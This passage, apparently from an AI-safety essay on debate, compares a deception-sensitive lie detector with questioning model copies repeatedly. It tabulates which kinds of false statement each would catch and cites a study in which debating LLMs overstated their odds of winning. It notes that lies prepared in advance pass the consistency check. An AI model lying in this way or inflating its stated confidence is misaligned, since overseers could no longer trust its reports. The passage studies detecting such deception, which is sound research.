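A detector of this type is meant to respond to deception and not to falsehood, so in principle it could separate lies from sincere errors. To confirm this, researchers would have to test it on statements that the model wrongly believes as well as on lies and true statements. If the detector worked perfectly, the two methods would compare as follows:

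| False statement | Copies questioned repeatedly | Perfect lie detector |
|---|---|---|
| Lie improvised on the spot | Likely to conflict | Detects it |
| Lie prepared in advance | Agree | Detects it |
| Detail made up without intent to deceive | May conflict | Finds no lie |
| Settled mistaken belief | Agree | Finds no lie |
| The false leaf among 1,024 | Agree | Finds almost nothing, since the author is 99.9% sure of it |

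A good detector might still catch the debater that wrote the 1,024-leaf argument exaggerating about its top two claims, but ordinary overconfidence would make the result harder to interpret. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), both debaters put their chance of winning above 75% in 61.7% of the debates between different models, and above 50% in every one. Their figures can't all be right, but nothing suggests they were lying. Even when models debated copies of themselves and knew their chance was 50%, both sides claimed more than that in about 62% of debates. An honest debater may overstate its confidence in a step as much as a liar does, so a detector would have to tell them apart by what each believes, not by how far its stated figure is from the truth.
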